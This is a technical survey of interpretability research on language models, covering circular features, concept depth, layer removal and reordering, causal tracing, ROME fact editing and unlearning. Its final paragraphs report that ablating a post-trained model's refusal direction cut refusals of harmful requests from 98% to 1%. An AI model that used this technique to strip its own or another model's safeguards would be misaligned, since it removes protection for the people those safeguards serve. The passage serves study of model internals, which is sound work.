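Some concepts need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, in order, and do the same with the months. If Monday is day 0, day k lies near

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

so moving two days ahead means turning by about 103 degrees. The researchers call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two parts that vary independently or never occur together. The circle qualifies because one coordinate restricts the other. Latitude and longitude, in their example, could be two separate features.

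The researchers found the circles with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors with similar directions and looked at the shape each group produced. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined measure of irreducibility. A high score alone therefore doesn't guarantee a feature that people can interpret.

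To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" The models answered 31 and 29 of 49 correctly, and did much better on months. The researchers then moved the hidden state at "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the state with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state. Moving the state to other points in the plane showed that the answer depends mainly on the angle.

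Changing the day at its own position stopped affecting the answer at about layers 15 to 17 of Mistral's 32, where the model copies the day to the last position. The circle of days is still visible at the day's own position at layer 30, so a probe would find the day there even though changing it no longer affects the answer.

The experiments also show that a direction learned at one layer can work poorly at another. A circle fitted by a probe at layer 8 had almost no effect at layer 6, where it changed the model's scores by an average of 0.03. The plane from the sparse autoencoder at layer 8 still worked at layer 6, with a change of −2.32 (more negative means a stronger effect). The model's representation of the day had therefore not changed much between the two layers, and the probe had probably picked up other features that happened to help at layer 8.

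Engels and colleagues regard the circle as linear in a broader sense, since it lies in a plane. But a method that erases a single direction would fail here, because the days would still be spread out along the plane's other direction. For most choices of the erased direction, all seven days would remain distinguishable.

It is less clear whether the circle represents continuous time. Mistral places "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggests that it does. *Spokes, not a Ring*, a 2026 reply, examined days in natural text and found few states between the seven points. It also swapped the day while keeping the preceding text the same, and found that the preceding text mostly shifted all seven positions together. With this shared shift subtracted, the scatter of each day's states was within 0.23 times the circle's radius.

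### When simple and complex concepts become decodable

In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that models acquire more complex concepts in deeper layers. They trained logistic-regression probes on nine datasets at every layer of nine models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The table gives the probes' accuracy, in percent, on seven of the datasets for the 13-billion-parameter Llama model.

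| Dataset and task | First layer | Depth 0.25 | Depth 0.5 | Depth 0.67 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities: is the city in this country? | 48.1 | 98.5 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| IMDb: is the film review positive? | 73.2 | 94.2 | 94.5 | 94.0 | 94.6 |
| HateEval: is the tweet hateful? | 71.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 83.8 | 83.5 |
| CommonClaim: is the general claim true? | 74.1 | 73.3 | 75.8 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
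| Counterfact: is the specific fact true? | 48.6 | 76.3 | 81.2 | 77.6 | 76.0 |
| StrategyQA: questions with unstated steps | 56.7 | 67.6 | 76.3 | 71.6 | 69.3 |
| Coinflip: is the coin still heads up? | 47.5 | 53.0 | 82.5 | 79.5 | 64.5 |

Cities and film reviews are almost fully decodable at a quarter of the depth, while most of the gain for coin flips comes between a quarter and a half. That fits the proposal, but "deeper" here means the middle of the network rather than the top. The three hardest tasks in the table become less decodable in later layers. In Gemma-7B, both reasoning tasks peak somewhat later, at about two thirds of the depth.

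CommonClaim also becomes more decodable with depth, even though its accuracy is flat. The probe's F1 score rose from 0.03 at the first layer to 0.46 at a quarter of the depth and 0.52 at half. Jin and colleagues take the flat accuracy as a sign that the models already understand the task in the shallow layers, but with an F1 score of 0.03, the first-layer probe must have reached 74% accuracy by almost always predicting the more common answer.

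The definition of complexity is partly circular too. Jin and colleagues call a dataset easy if probes do well at shallow or middle layers, which all but guarantees that complex datasets need deeper layers. They also measured difficulty separately by asking three chat models the questions. The models were least accurate on Coinflip, CommonClaim and Sarcasm (a set of news headlines), yet Jin and colleagues classify CommonClaim and Sarcasm as easy. Their claim that larger models converge on a concept at earlier layers depends on a "converging point", which their formula defines as the last layer where accuracy changes by less than 3%. On a flat curve that is always the top layer, so the accuracies themselves are a better guide.

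### A direction for a hidden rule

A concept could be decodable at one depth and acquire a consistent direction only in deeper layers. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) tested this with a game in which the model sees a made-up word such as "baf", chooses left or right, and learns its reward. One of two opposite hidden rules determines the correct choice for each of four words, and the active rule changes without warning. After one mistake, a player who understands this can reverse its choices for all four words, including those it hasn't seen since the change.

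Zeng and Wang ran the game on eleven Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They compared sessions in which a model made this inference with sessions in which it didn't, and divided the layers into lower, middle and higher thirds. They tested ordinary decoding and whether a classifier for the rule still worked on words it had not been trained on. They also measured parallelism, the cosine similarity between the shifts in different words' representations from one rule to the other. If "baf" shifts by (1, 0) and "teq" by (0, 1), parallelism is 0, but a classifier may still separate the rules perfectly.

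Word identity could be decoded with about 99% accuracy in both groups of sessions and was well established in the lower layers. The rule became clearer with depth. In the higher layers, decoding of the rule was more accurate in sessions with inference (92% compared with 84%) and transferred better to new words (92% compared with 81%). Parallelism was also higher in these sessions (0.53 compared with 0.45), but a cosine of 0.53 is still an angle of 58 degrees, so the words share a direction only loosely.

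Model size could explain part of this contrast, because larger models made the inference more often (correlation 0.83) and also represented the rule more clearly. The sessions with inference therefore come disproportionately from large models, which may differ from smaller ones in many other ways.

Zeng and Wang also intervened by training models to make the steps for the rule, the response and the reward more parallel, leaving out the usual objective of predicting text. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16% to 43%. When they applied this training to one third of the layers at a time, accuracy on the first test of inference rose by 5 percentage points for the lower third, 17 for the middle and 21 for the higher. The gain for the lower third was not statistically significant after correction, and the confidence intervals for the other two overlap. These results suggest that the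 training works better on the middle and higher layers than on the lower ones, but they don't identify a best layer.

It also doesn't show that parallel directions alone produce the gain. The training objective used the correct rule for every trial to decide which hidden states to compare, so the models received information about the hidden rule along with the geometric constraint. Training with shuffled rule labels would help separate the two effects.

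## What happens when layers are removed or swapped

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Deleting a layer or running it out of order tests what the model's output depends on. If BERT's "pipeline" were strict, so that each layer needed the layer below to complete its step first, almost any such change should ruin the predictions. For example, a layer that links pronouns to nouns would fail if the layer that finds the nouns ran after it.

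The residual stream makes such strict dependence less likely. Let f_l(x) be the vector that layer l adds to the stream when its input is x. After layers 10 and 11, the hidden state is normally

h_9 + f_10(h_9) + f_11(h_9 + f_10(h_9))

Without layer 10 it is

h_9 + f_11(h_9)

and with the two layers swapped it is

h_9 + f_11(h_9) + f_10(h_9 + f_11(h_9))

Deleting layer 10 removes its contribution and changes layer 11's input, whereas swapping the two layers changes only their inputs. The swap makes almost no difference if each layer adds roughly the same vector whether or not the other has run first.

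### Deleting and swapping single layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of deleting each layer, and of swapping each pair of neighbouring layers, in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. These models have 12 to 48 layers and up to 6.9 billion parameters. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions. Swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one.

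That range evidently leaves out the first layer. Deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model and spread the predictions over very many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but GPT-2's predictions changed little.

The percentages describe single tokens, so they overstate how robust the models would be in use. If each token had an independent 5% chance of changing, a 20-token answer would stay the same only about 36% of the time (0.95^20).

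Swapping neighbouring layers also tests only whether those layers depend on each other. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts subtracted one layer's contribution from the inputs of all later layers in Llama 3.1 70B to find which of them build on it directly. The layers that did were not always nearby. A model could therefore tolerate every swap of neighbours and still rely on steps that must happen in order at, say, layers 10, 25 and 38.

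### Four proposed stages

To explain why the first and last layers are fragile and the middle ones are not, Lad and colleagues propose that decoders work in four stages. They looked for evidence in five model families: GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5.

In the first stage, "detokenization", the model joins tokens into words and names. Attention in the early layers goes mainly to nearby tokens, and less so in deeper layers. One attention head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B connects the last piece of a four-token word mostly to the word's first piece, which it doesn't do for random tokens. Csordás and colleagues object that the decline in local attention could also mean that deeper layers attend to a broader set of tokens. The fragility of the first layer is also weak evidence for this stage. Lad and colleagues regard that layer as an extension of the token table, so deleting it gives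 the later layers an unfamiliar kind of input, which would break the model whatever linguistic role the first layer has.

The next stage is "feature engineering". Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. The probes were most accurate in the middle layers, where the logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions, so information about meaning seems to be available before the model uses it to choose a token. But even there, the probes were right only a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

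From about the middle layer onward, the logit lens predictions become more certain and closer to the model's final output. Lad and colleagues call this stage "prediction ensembling" because they think many neurons contribute to each prediction. Multiplying an MLP neuron's output weights by the model's output matrix shows how the neuron changes each token's score. "Prediction neurons" strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, and "suppression neurons" strongly lower the scores of a few. Prediction neurons appear around the middle layer and are most common about 85% of the way through the model.

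To test whether these neurons work as an ensemble, the researchers trained probes on them to predict whether the next token ends in "-ing". Groups of neurons did better than single ones, and sometimes better than the model itself. This is weaker evidence for an ensemble than it seems, because a probe with more inputs will usually do better, and a yes-or-no question is easier than choosing from the whole vocabulary.

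In the last few layers, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons and the MLPs add longer vectors to the residual stream. Lad and colleagues call this final stage "residual sharpening" and suggest that it removes features that are no longer useful. The name doesn't always fit, because predictions become less certain in the final layers of some Pythia models.

### Removing blocks of deep layers

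Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed many layers at once from seven models with up to 70 billion parameters. To remove n layers, they looked for the block of n layers that changes the direction of the last token's hidden state least, as measured by

d = (1/π) arccos(cos(h_l, h_(l+n)))

A cosine similarity of 0.95, for example, corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees and a d of 0.1. The blocks with the smallest d were mostly in the deeper part of the network, but blocks that included the last layer had some of the largest values. After removing a block, the researchers sometimes "healed" the model with a small amount of fine-tuning on web text.

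On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, accuracy stayed almost flat as layers were removed, then fell suddenly to the level of guessing. The fall came when about 20% of the layers had been removed from the Qwen models, 25% from Phi-2, 35% from Mistral 7B and 45% to 55% from the Llama 2 family. Healing the models by fine-tuning them on web text raised these thresholds only slightly, so they can't have relearned most of the answers from that text.

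Gromov and colleagues infer that the shallow layers probably play a critical role in storing knowledge. But in healed models, the error in predicting ordinary text rose steadily from the first removal onward, with no jump at the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. A multiple-choice score can therefore stay flat while the model gets worse. In a related 2024 pruning study, Kim and colleagues found that answers to factual questions and long responses remained worse even after retraining.

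Removing the deepest layers, apart from the last, worked almost as well as choosing which block to remove by its angle, but only after healing. Without healing, accuracy fell quickly. A little training can thus make up for the loss of the deep layers on this kind of test, but the original model may still use them.

### Running the middle layers in the wrong order

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) left the layers in place but changed how they ran. They tested the 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 24-layer BERT, and compared the changes by average or median benchmark score.

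| Change to a group of middle layers | Rank (1 = least damage) |
|---|---|
| Run them side by side on the same input, average the results, and feed the average back in, three times in total | 1 |
| Run them in random order | 2 |
| Run them in reverse order | 3 |
| Run them side by side once | 4 |
| Skip them | 5 |
| Replace each with a copy of the central layer | 6 |

Running the layers in reverse order does less damage than skipping them, so they still contribute when their inputs come from the wrong layers. But they also depend on each other, since feeding the average of their outputs back into them improves the results by giving each layer access to what the others have added.

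The last row is evidence that the middle layers don't all do the same thing, since replacing them with copies of the central layer would otherwise have changed nothing. The amount of damage is a weaker guide to how different the layers are, because Sun and colleagues found that repeating the layer moves hidden states away from the region the middle layers normally share, which is harmful in itself.

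The results for BERT are harder to interpret because the standard evaluation includes fine-tuning, so the altered model could adapt. Among decoders, Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2, while Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order.

### Arithmetic and reasoning

In both studies, GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, was among the most fragile benchmarks. In Gromov and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2 70B, accuracy on it fell with any amount of pruning. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, scores on GSM8K and on ARC, a set of science exam questions, fell fastest under most changes, and GSM8K was the only benchmark where performance did not decline gradually when layers ran side by side.

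In one example, a customer buys three pairs each of shorts, trousers and shoes. With some middle layers running in parallel, Llama 2 set up the right multiplications but calculated 3 × $16.50 as $50.50 and 3 × $42 as $142. The unmodified model got all the results right. This is a single example, but it suggests that the change affected the model's arithmetic more than its understanding of the problem.

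Removing or reordering layers may hurt arithmetic because it needs several steps in the right order within a single pass. Another explanation is that a calculation has to be exactly right, and small errors accumulate over a long answer. Gromov and colleagues tried to rule out the second explanation by having pruned models write out their reasoning before answering MMLU questions, and accuracy again stayed flat at first as more layers were removed. However, the unpruned model scored only about 43% this way, compared with 69% when answering directly. The written reasoning evidently wasn't helping, so damage to it might not have shown up in the score.

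It is also unclear whether "reasoning" is the right name for the ability that suffers. In Gromov and colleagues' study, performance deteriorated immediately on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. They count HellaSwag as a reasoning task, while Sun and colleagues count it among the "semantic" tasks that depend less on the order of layers. Sun and colleagues disturbed layers around the middle of a small model, whereas Gromov and colleagues mostly removed deeper layers from a large one.

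### Does a harder problem use more layers?

If mathematics requires many successive steps, harder problems should depend on deeper layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the contributions of later layers:

relative change at layer l = |c_l − c'_l| / |c_l|

Here c_l is what layer l normally adds to the stream and c'_l is what it adds after the skip. A value of 0.2 means the contribution changed by a fifth of its length.

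Skipping a layer in the first half considerably changed what later layers contributed. Skipping one in the second half changed this much less, but affected the output about as much. When layers were skipped only at earlier positions in the text, those in the second half, apart from a few at the very top, had almost no effect on later positions. The second-half layers seem to work mostly on the token the model is about to produce, without relying much on one another.

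To compare problems, Csordás and colleagues averaged the layer numbers, weighted by each layer's effect e_l on later positions:

depth score = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l

The score was no higher on harder competition mathematics problems or on questions that required the model to combine more facts. However, each level had only 20 examples, and problems that are harder for humans don't necessarily take a model more steps. Small models trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps, so transformers can learn to vary the depth they use.

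Linear maps trained to predict the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B version worked best between layers at the same relative depth, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar processing over more layers. The larger model could still do something new in the part of its hidden states that the maps fail to predict.

Later layers may be weak because of where normalization is placed, an explanation known as the "curse of depth" that *Void in Language Models* (2025) summarizes. Most current models don't normalize the residual stream itself, so it can grow with depth. If the stream has length 100, a layer that adds a perpendicular vector of length 10 turns it by less than 6 degrees, and so does little more than pass its input on.

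Later studies mostly confirm the pattern but show that it depends on the model. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that Qwen 2.5 models underuse their depth across sizes, training methods and tasks, although its logit lens measures were somewhat unstable. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports the same for protein models, except that in ESM3 the earliest layers have the weakest effects.

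The results in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) are compatible with those of Csordás and colleagues, although they seem to conflict. In the two models trained for the paper, which normalize at different places, removing a layer did more damage the deeper it was, apart from the first layer. The paper measured damage by how well the model predicted text, and Csordás and colleagues also found that late layers matter for the current prediction.

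Two studies from May 2026 suggest that which layers are redundant depends on the model and on how redundancy is tested. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* reports that similar layers are neighbours in some architectures and spread across the network in others. *No Free Swap* tests whether two layers are equivalent in two ways, by copying one layer's weights over the other's and by exchanging the two layers. In Qwen3-8B, the tests disagreed about which layers to remove, and removing those chosen by the exchange test did several times less damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, both tests led to equally good choices.

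### Gradual refinement or stages

Researchers have interpreted these results in two ways. In one, every layer moves the hidden state slightly closer to the final prediction, so removing one layer has little effect. In the other, the layers fall into a few stages, and those in the same stage do overlapping work.

The idea that layers refine a prediction fits the second half of the network well, where predictions read through the logit lens gradually approach the final output and layers depend little on each other. It fits the first half less well, where later layers build on earlier ones and the logit lens shows little progress towards the answer. The change between the halves is also fairly abrupt in Llama 3.1 70B, which favours the view that the network works in distinct stages.

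The number of stages is less certain. Lad and colleagues propose four, Sun and colleagues distinguish beginning, middle and ending layers, and Csordás and colleagues mainly contrast two halves. The peak in intrinsic dimension would suggest another boundary. Some of the evidence for stages comes from blocks of layers with similar hidden states, but neighbouring states would be similar anyway, because each layer only adds its output to the previous state. The best-supported division is between the first half of the layers, which produces results that later positions use, and the second half, which mostly refines the current prediction. The layers at both ends have special roles.

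On either reading, a layer may encode specific information even if deleting it does little harm. Deletion removes only what the layer would have added to the residual stream and leaves what earlier layers wrote there. Other components may also compensate for the loss, as the backup components found with activation patching do.

Averages can also hide a specific loss, as Lad and colleagues acknowledge. If one layer supplies facts about a person, and those facts matter for one token in 100,000, losing all of them would lower the share of unchanged predictions by at most 0.001 percentage points. Gromov and colleagues suggest testing whether performance on different kinds of questions fails at different depths, which could indicate where different knowledge is stored. For unlearning, it would be useful to compare how removing a layer affects performance on the forget set and the retain set. A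 layer whose removal harms only the forget set is a far better candidate to edit than the first layer, whose removal harms everything.

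## How a stored fact is recalled across the layers

To complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a decoder has to produce "Paris" at the last word, "of", but the only words that identify the landmark are "Eiffel" and "Tower", earlier in the sentence. Researchers call "Eiffel Tower" the subject and the words after it the relation. Average scores barely change when a model loses a single fact, so researchers have traced individual facts through the layers, and some have used the results to choose which weights to modify.

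### Corrupting the subject and restoring one state

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that needs three runs. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the subject's token vectors, so the model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about. The third run is also corrupted, but the researchers put back one saved state, such as the one at "Tower" after layer 15, and let the later layers continue from there. Two differences summarize the result:

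total effect = P_clean(Paris) − P_corrupted(Paris)

indirect effect = P_restored(Paris) − P_corrupted(Paris)

If the probability of "Paris" is 90% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 40% after restoring the state at "Tower", the total effect is 80 percentage points and the indirect effect of that state is 30.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The average total effect was 18.6 points. States at the last position in the last layers had a large indirect effect, as expected, because the answer has to appear there. More surprisingly, states at the subject's last token ("Tower" in the example) were also influential in much earlier layers. Their effect peaked at layer 15, where restoring one state recovered 8.7 points, almost half the total. Restoring only MLP outputs at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared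 with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last position.

As with any patched state, the fact may have come from earlier layers. To test what the MLPs contribute, the researchers again restored states at the subject's last token, but held the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while restoring those in higher layers kept most of its effect. This suggests that the lowest layers' states at "Tower" identify the landmark, and the next MLPs add its location, which is already present in the higher layers' states. Holding the attention outputs fixed made no such difference.

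### Writing a new fact into one layer

Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recognize a subject and add its properties, which attention later copies to the last position. They also conjectured that any one of these MLPs could store any fact. To test this, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which writes a new fact into a single MLP.

ROME treats the MLP's second matrix, W, as a lookup table. The vector k that enters this matrix is the key, and the output Wk is the value. ROME averages the keys from several texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" to get k*, and searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Rome", for example. It then replaces W with

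Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The new matrix returns exactly v* for the key k*. The matrix C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, so that the edit changes their outputs as little as possible. If keys varied equally in all directions, C would cancel out, and the output for any other key k would change by (k · k*) / |k*|² times the change for k*. For k* = (1, 0), the output for a key at (0, 1) would stay the same, but the output for a key at (0.8, 0.6), perhaps for another tower, would change by 80% as much as the output for k*.

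To measure such side effects, the researchers built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements with paraphrases and similar subjects. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 96% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, the true answer remained more probable 75% of the time, compared with 78% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer scored 88% on paraphrases but only 40% on similar subjects.

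ROME's edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalized best to paraphrases at layer 18, close to the peak in causal tracing. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that these layers store facts. But ROME searches for any vector that produces the new answer, so an edit could succeed at a layer that played no part in recalling the old answer.

### Enrichment, relation, extraction

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, looked at how the model gets from the subject to the answer. They used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J, and kept only those that the model completed correctly. They describe recall in three steps:

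1. Early and middle MLPs enrich the state at "Tower" with many things the model associates with the landmark.
2. The last position receives information about the relation, so its state now represents a request for a city.
3. Attention in the upper layers uses this request to extract "Paris" from the state at "Tower".

For the first step, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the subject's last token and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They measured the share of these that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose with depth to nearly 50%. Averaging the subject's original token vectors gave only 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J, so most of the associations must come from the layers. Setting the outputs of ten successive early MLPs to zero at the subject's last token lowered the share at layer 40 of GPT-2 by about 88%. Doing the same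 to attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%.

Some of these associations are not facts. At layer 40, the state for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, has "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" among its top tokens, but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The logit lens is also less reliable in early layers, which could exaggerate the rise. Geva and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole trend, because the share was still rising in the last few layers, where the lens is more accurate.

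Blocking the last position's attention to chosen words in a group of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J) shows when information from those words reaches it. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, but in earlier layers. The relation therefore arrives before the subject information, even in prompts that put the two in a different order. Mistral 7B similarly copies the day of the week to the last position about halfway up its layers.

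Evidence for the third step comes from applying the output matrix to what each attention sublayer adds at the last position. For 68% of prompts in GPT-2, the top token in at least one layer was the model's final answer, compared with 31% for MLP outputs. The attention figure fell to 30% when the last position could not attend to the subject, though some information could still reach it through the words in between.

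Attention also does more than copy the most prominent token in the subject's state, since the answer's average rank there was about 1,000 out of some 50,000 tokens just before extraction. In 30% of extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one attention head linked a subject token to the answer. In GPT-2, most of these heads were in layers 24 to 45. This conflicts with the idea that only MLPs store facts, although the calculation uses the original token vectors rather than the enriched states that the heads receive.

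How much factual recall relies on MLPs or attention may also depend on the model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs are important in GPT-type models, but reports that factual associations in Qwen-type models are more concentrated in attention. An unlearning method that changes only MLPs could therefore miss more factual associations in a Qwen-type model than in a GPT-type model.

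### Does tracing find the best layer to edit?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew to test whether a fact has to be edited at the layer with the strongest causal tracing effect. For many of these facts, the strongest effect was in layers that editing methods don't normally use, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet editing the usual layers still worked.

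For each fact, the researchers measured the share of the lost probability that restoring a group of five neighbouring layers' MLP outputs recovered. In the example with 90%, 10% and 40%, this share would be 30/80, or 0.375. They then used ROME to edit the fact separately at nine layers from 1 to 28, and measured success by

rewrite score = (P_after(Rome) − P_before(Rome)) / (1 − P_before(Rome))

Tracing did not reliably identify the best layer to edit, because layers with a stronger tracing effect did not generally have higher rewrite scores. The correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, while the tracing effect explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing the particular fact added 0.1 percentage points to what the choice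 of layer already explained.

The 94.7% needs careful interpretation because most of the variation must come from ROME's failure at layer 28, the last layer. ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer tested. The three-step account suggests that ROME fails at layer 28 because it writes the new fact at the subject's last token, and no attention remains after that layer to carry the fact to the last position. At the other layers, the scores were so close to the maximum that tracing had little variation left to explain.

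This ceiling doesn't fully explain the result. Hase and colleagues repeated the test with three other editing methods and four other goals. One goal, fact erasure, is close to unlearning because it lowers the probability of the true answer. Another, fact forcing, imitates causal tracing by training the model to give the true answer when the subject is noisy. Across all combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more room for tracing to help. Tracing still added at most 3.2 points, and that was for fact forcing, which has no practical use. The results were similar with GPT-2 XL, another dataset, and scores based on paraphrases and similar subjects.

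Meng and colleagues found a match between tracing and editing because they compared averages over many facts. Both results can hold, since middle layers may be good places to edit on average even though a fact's own tracing curve does not indicate where to edit that fact.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what several others have added to the residual stream. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They found this puzzling because they believed that rearranging a transformer's layers would badly damage it. Later experiments make it less puzzling by showing that GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 tolerate a fair amount of reordering in their middle layers. Hase and colleagues also conclude that tracing finds the states that carry a fact, which need not be where changing the weights works best. They still credit tracing with identifying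 the subject's last token as the right position to edit.

### Targeting fact lookup instead

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree that causal tracing is a poor guide, but they blame the method rather than localization in general. Tracing scores a component by its effect on the output, which they argue favours the components that extract an answer and put it in the required format. Disabling those components stops one kind of prompt from working but leaves the fact in the hidden states, where another prompt may reach it. They propose instead changing the MLPs that look up the fact.

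They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. One dataset contained 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football. To find the lookup MLPs, the researchers trained probes to predict each athlete's sport and chose the layers where accuracy rose rapidly. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models. Another dataset, CounterFact, has too many possible answers for such probes, so they used two-stage patching instead. They first identified components that affected the output directly, which they took to be the extraction mechanism, and then looked for MLPs that affected the output through those components.

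The table shows the results of training different parts of a model to forget which athletes play basketball. All figures are accuracies in percent. Attribution patching is a fast approximation of causal tracing, and MMLU measures general knowledge.

| Part of the model trained | Basketball, usual prompt | Other athletes | Basketball, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
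| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 99.4 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 98.5 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

After unlearning with attribution patching, the model still gives the right sport for three quarters of the athletes when the question is multiple choice, though the unlearning seems perfect in the original format. Training the fact-lookup MLPs avoids this, and training the whole model mostly does too, without needing to know where the fact is. Localization seems mainly to reduce side effects, and the difference on MMLU is less than two points. An accuracy of 11% isn't necessarily better than 20%, because a model that had never learned about these athletes might guess right about a quarter of the time with four sports to choose from. The lower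 score could mean that the model now avoids the word "basketball".

Fact-lookup edits had a clearer advantage when Guo and colleagues assigned new sports to small groups of 16 or 64 athletes. Only edits to the fact-lookup MLPs carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where they led the other approaches by more than 40 points. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models recovered up to 63% of the original answers after edits to components chosen by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after fact-lookup edits. On this test, however, training the whole model or random components was competitive with targeting fact lookup. For CounterFact, models recovered no more than 7% under any approach, so the test couldn't distinguish between them.

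The researchers also probed the edited models for the original sport. Probes in some early layers still found it almost every time after edits based on tracing, and probes found it least often after fact-lookup edits. This is partly because the researchers had picked the fact-lookup layers where probes began to succeed, so edits there were the most likely to make early probes fail. The multiple-choice results are better evidence because the researchers hadn't used such questions to choose the layers or train the model.

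These findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. Guo and colleagues chose layers for a whole dataset and model, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing could pick a layer for each fact, and their own regressions showed that the choice of layer matters. The two studies also measured success differently. A high rewrite score shows that the model gives the new answer, but the old one could still be accessible in other ways, and that matters more for unlearning.

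### What post-training leaves in place

GPT-2 and GPT-J are base models, trained only to predict text. Most models that people use have also had post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If post-training moved facts to different layers, results from base models would be of little use for unlearning.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They asked each model whether statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" were true, and patched in internal states from a matching true statement about Paris. This mapped the layers and positions where the patch changed the model's judgement. The maps for the base and final versions of Llama had a correlation of at least 0.98 on all seven datasets.

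The agreement is probably a little weaker than that suggests. Before comparing the maps, the researchers set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, which hides differences among weak effects. Some of the remaining values differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also say the maps show "storage locations", but patching hidden states can't locate the weights that supplied a fact.

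States from the base model nearly always worked when patched into the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. Post-training therefore seems to keep the old representations of facts and add new ones. The truth direction also survived post-training. For statements about cities, the base model's direction changed the post-trained Llama's judgements as effectively as the post-trained model's own (0.90 compared with 0.88, where 1 is a complete reversal).

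Refusal behaved differently. The post-trained Llama refused 98% of harmful requests. Deleting its own refusal direction from the hidden states cut this to 1%, but deleting the base model's direction only cut it to 95%. Adding its own direction to harmless requests produced refusals in 100% of cases, compared with 8% for the base model's direction. Adding the base model's direction had a larger effect in an intermediate version of Llama that had gone through only the first stage of post-training, producing refusals in 85% of cases.

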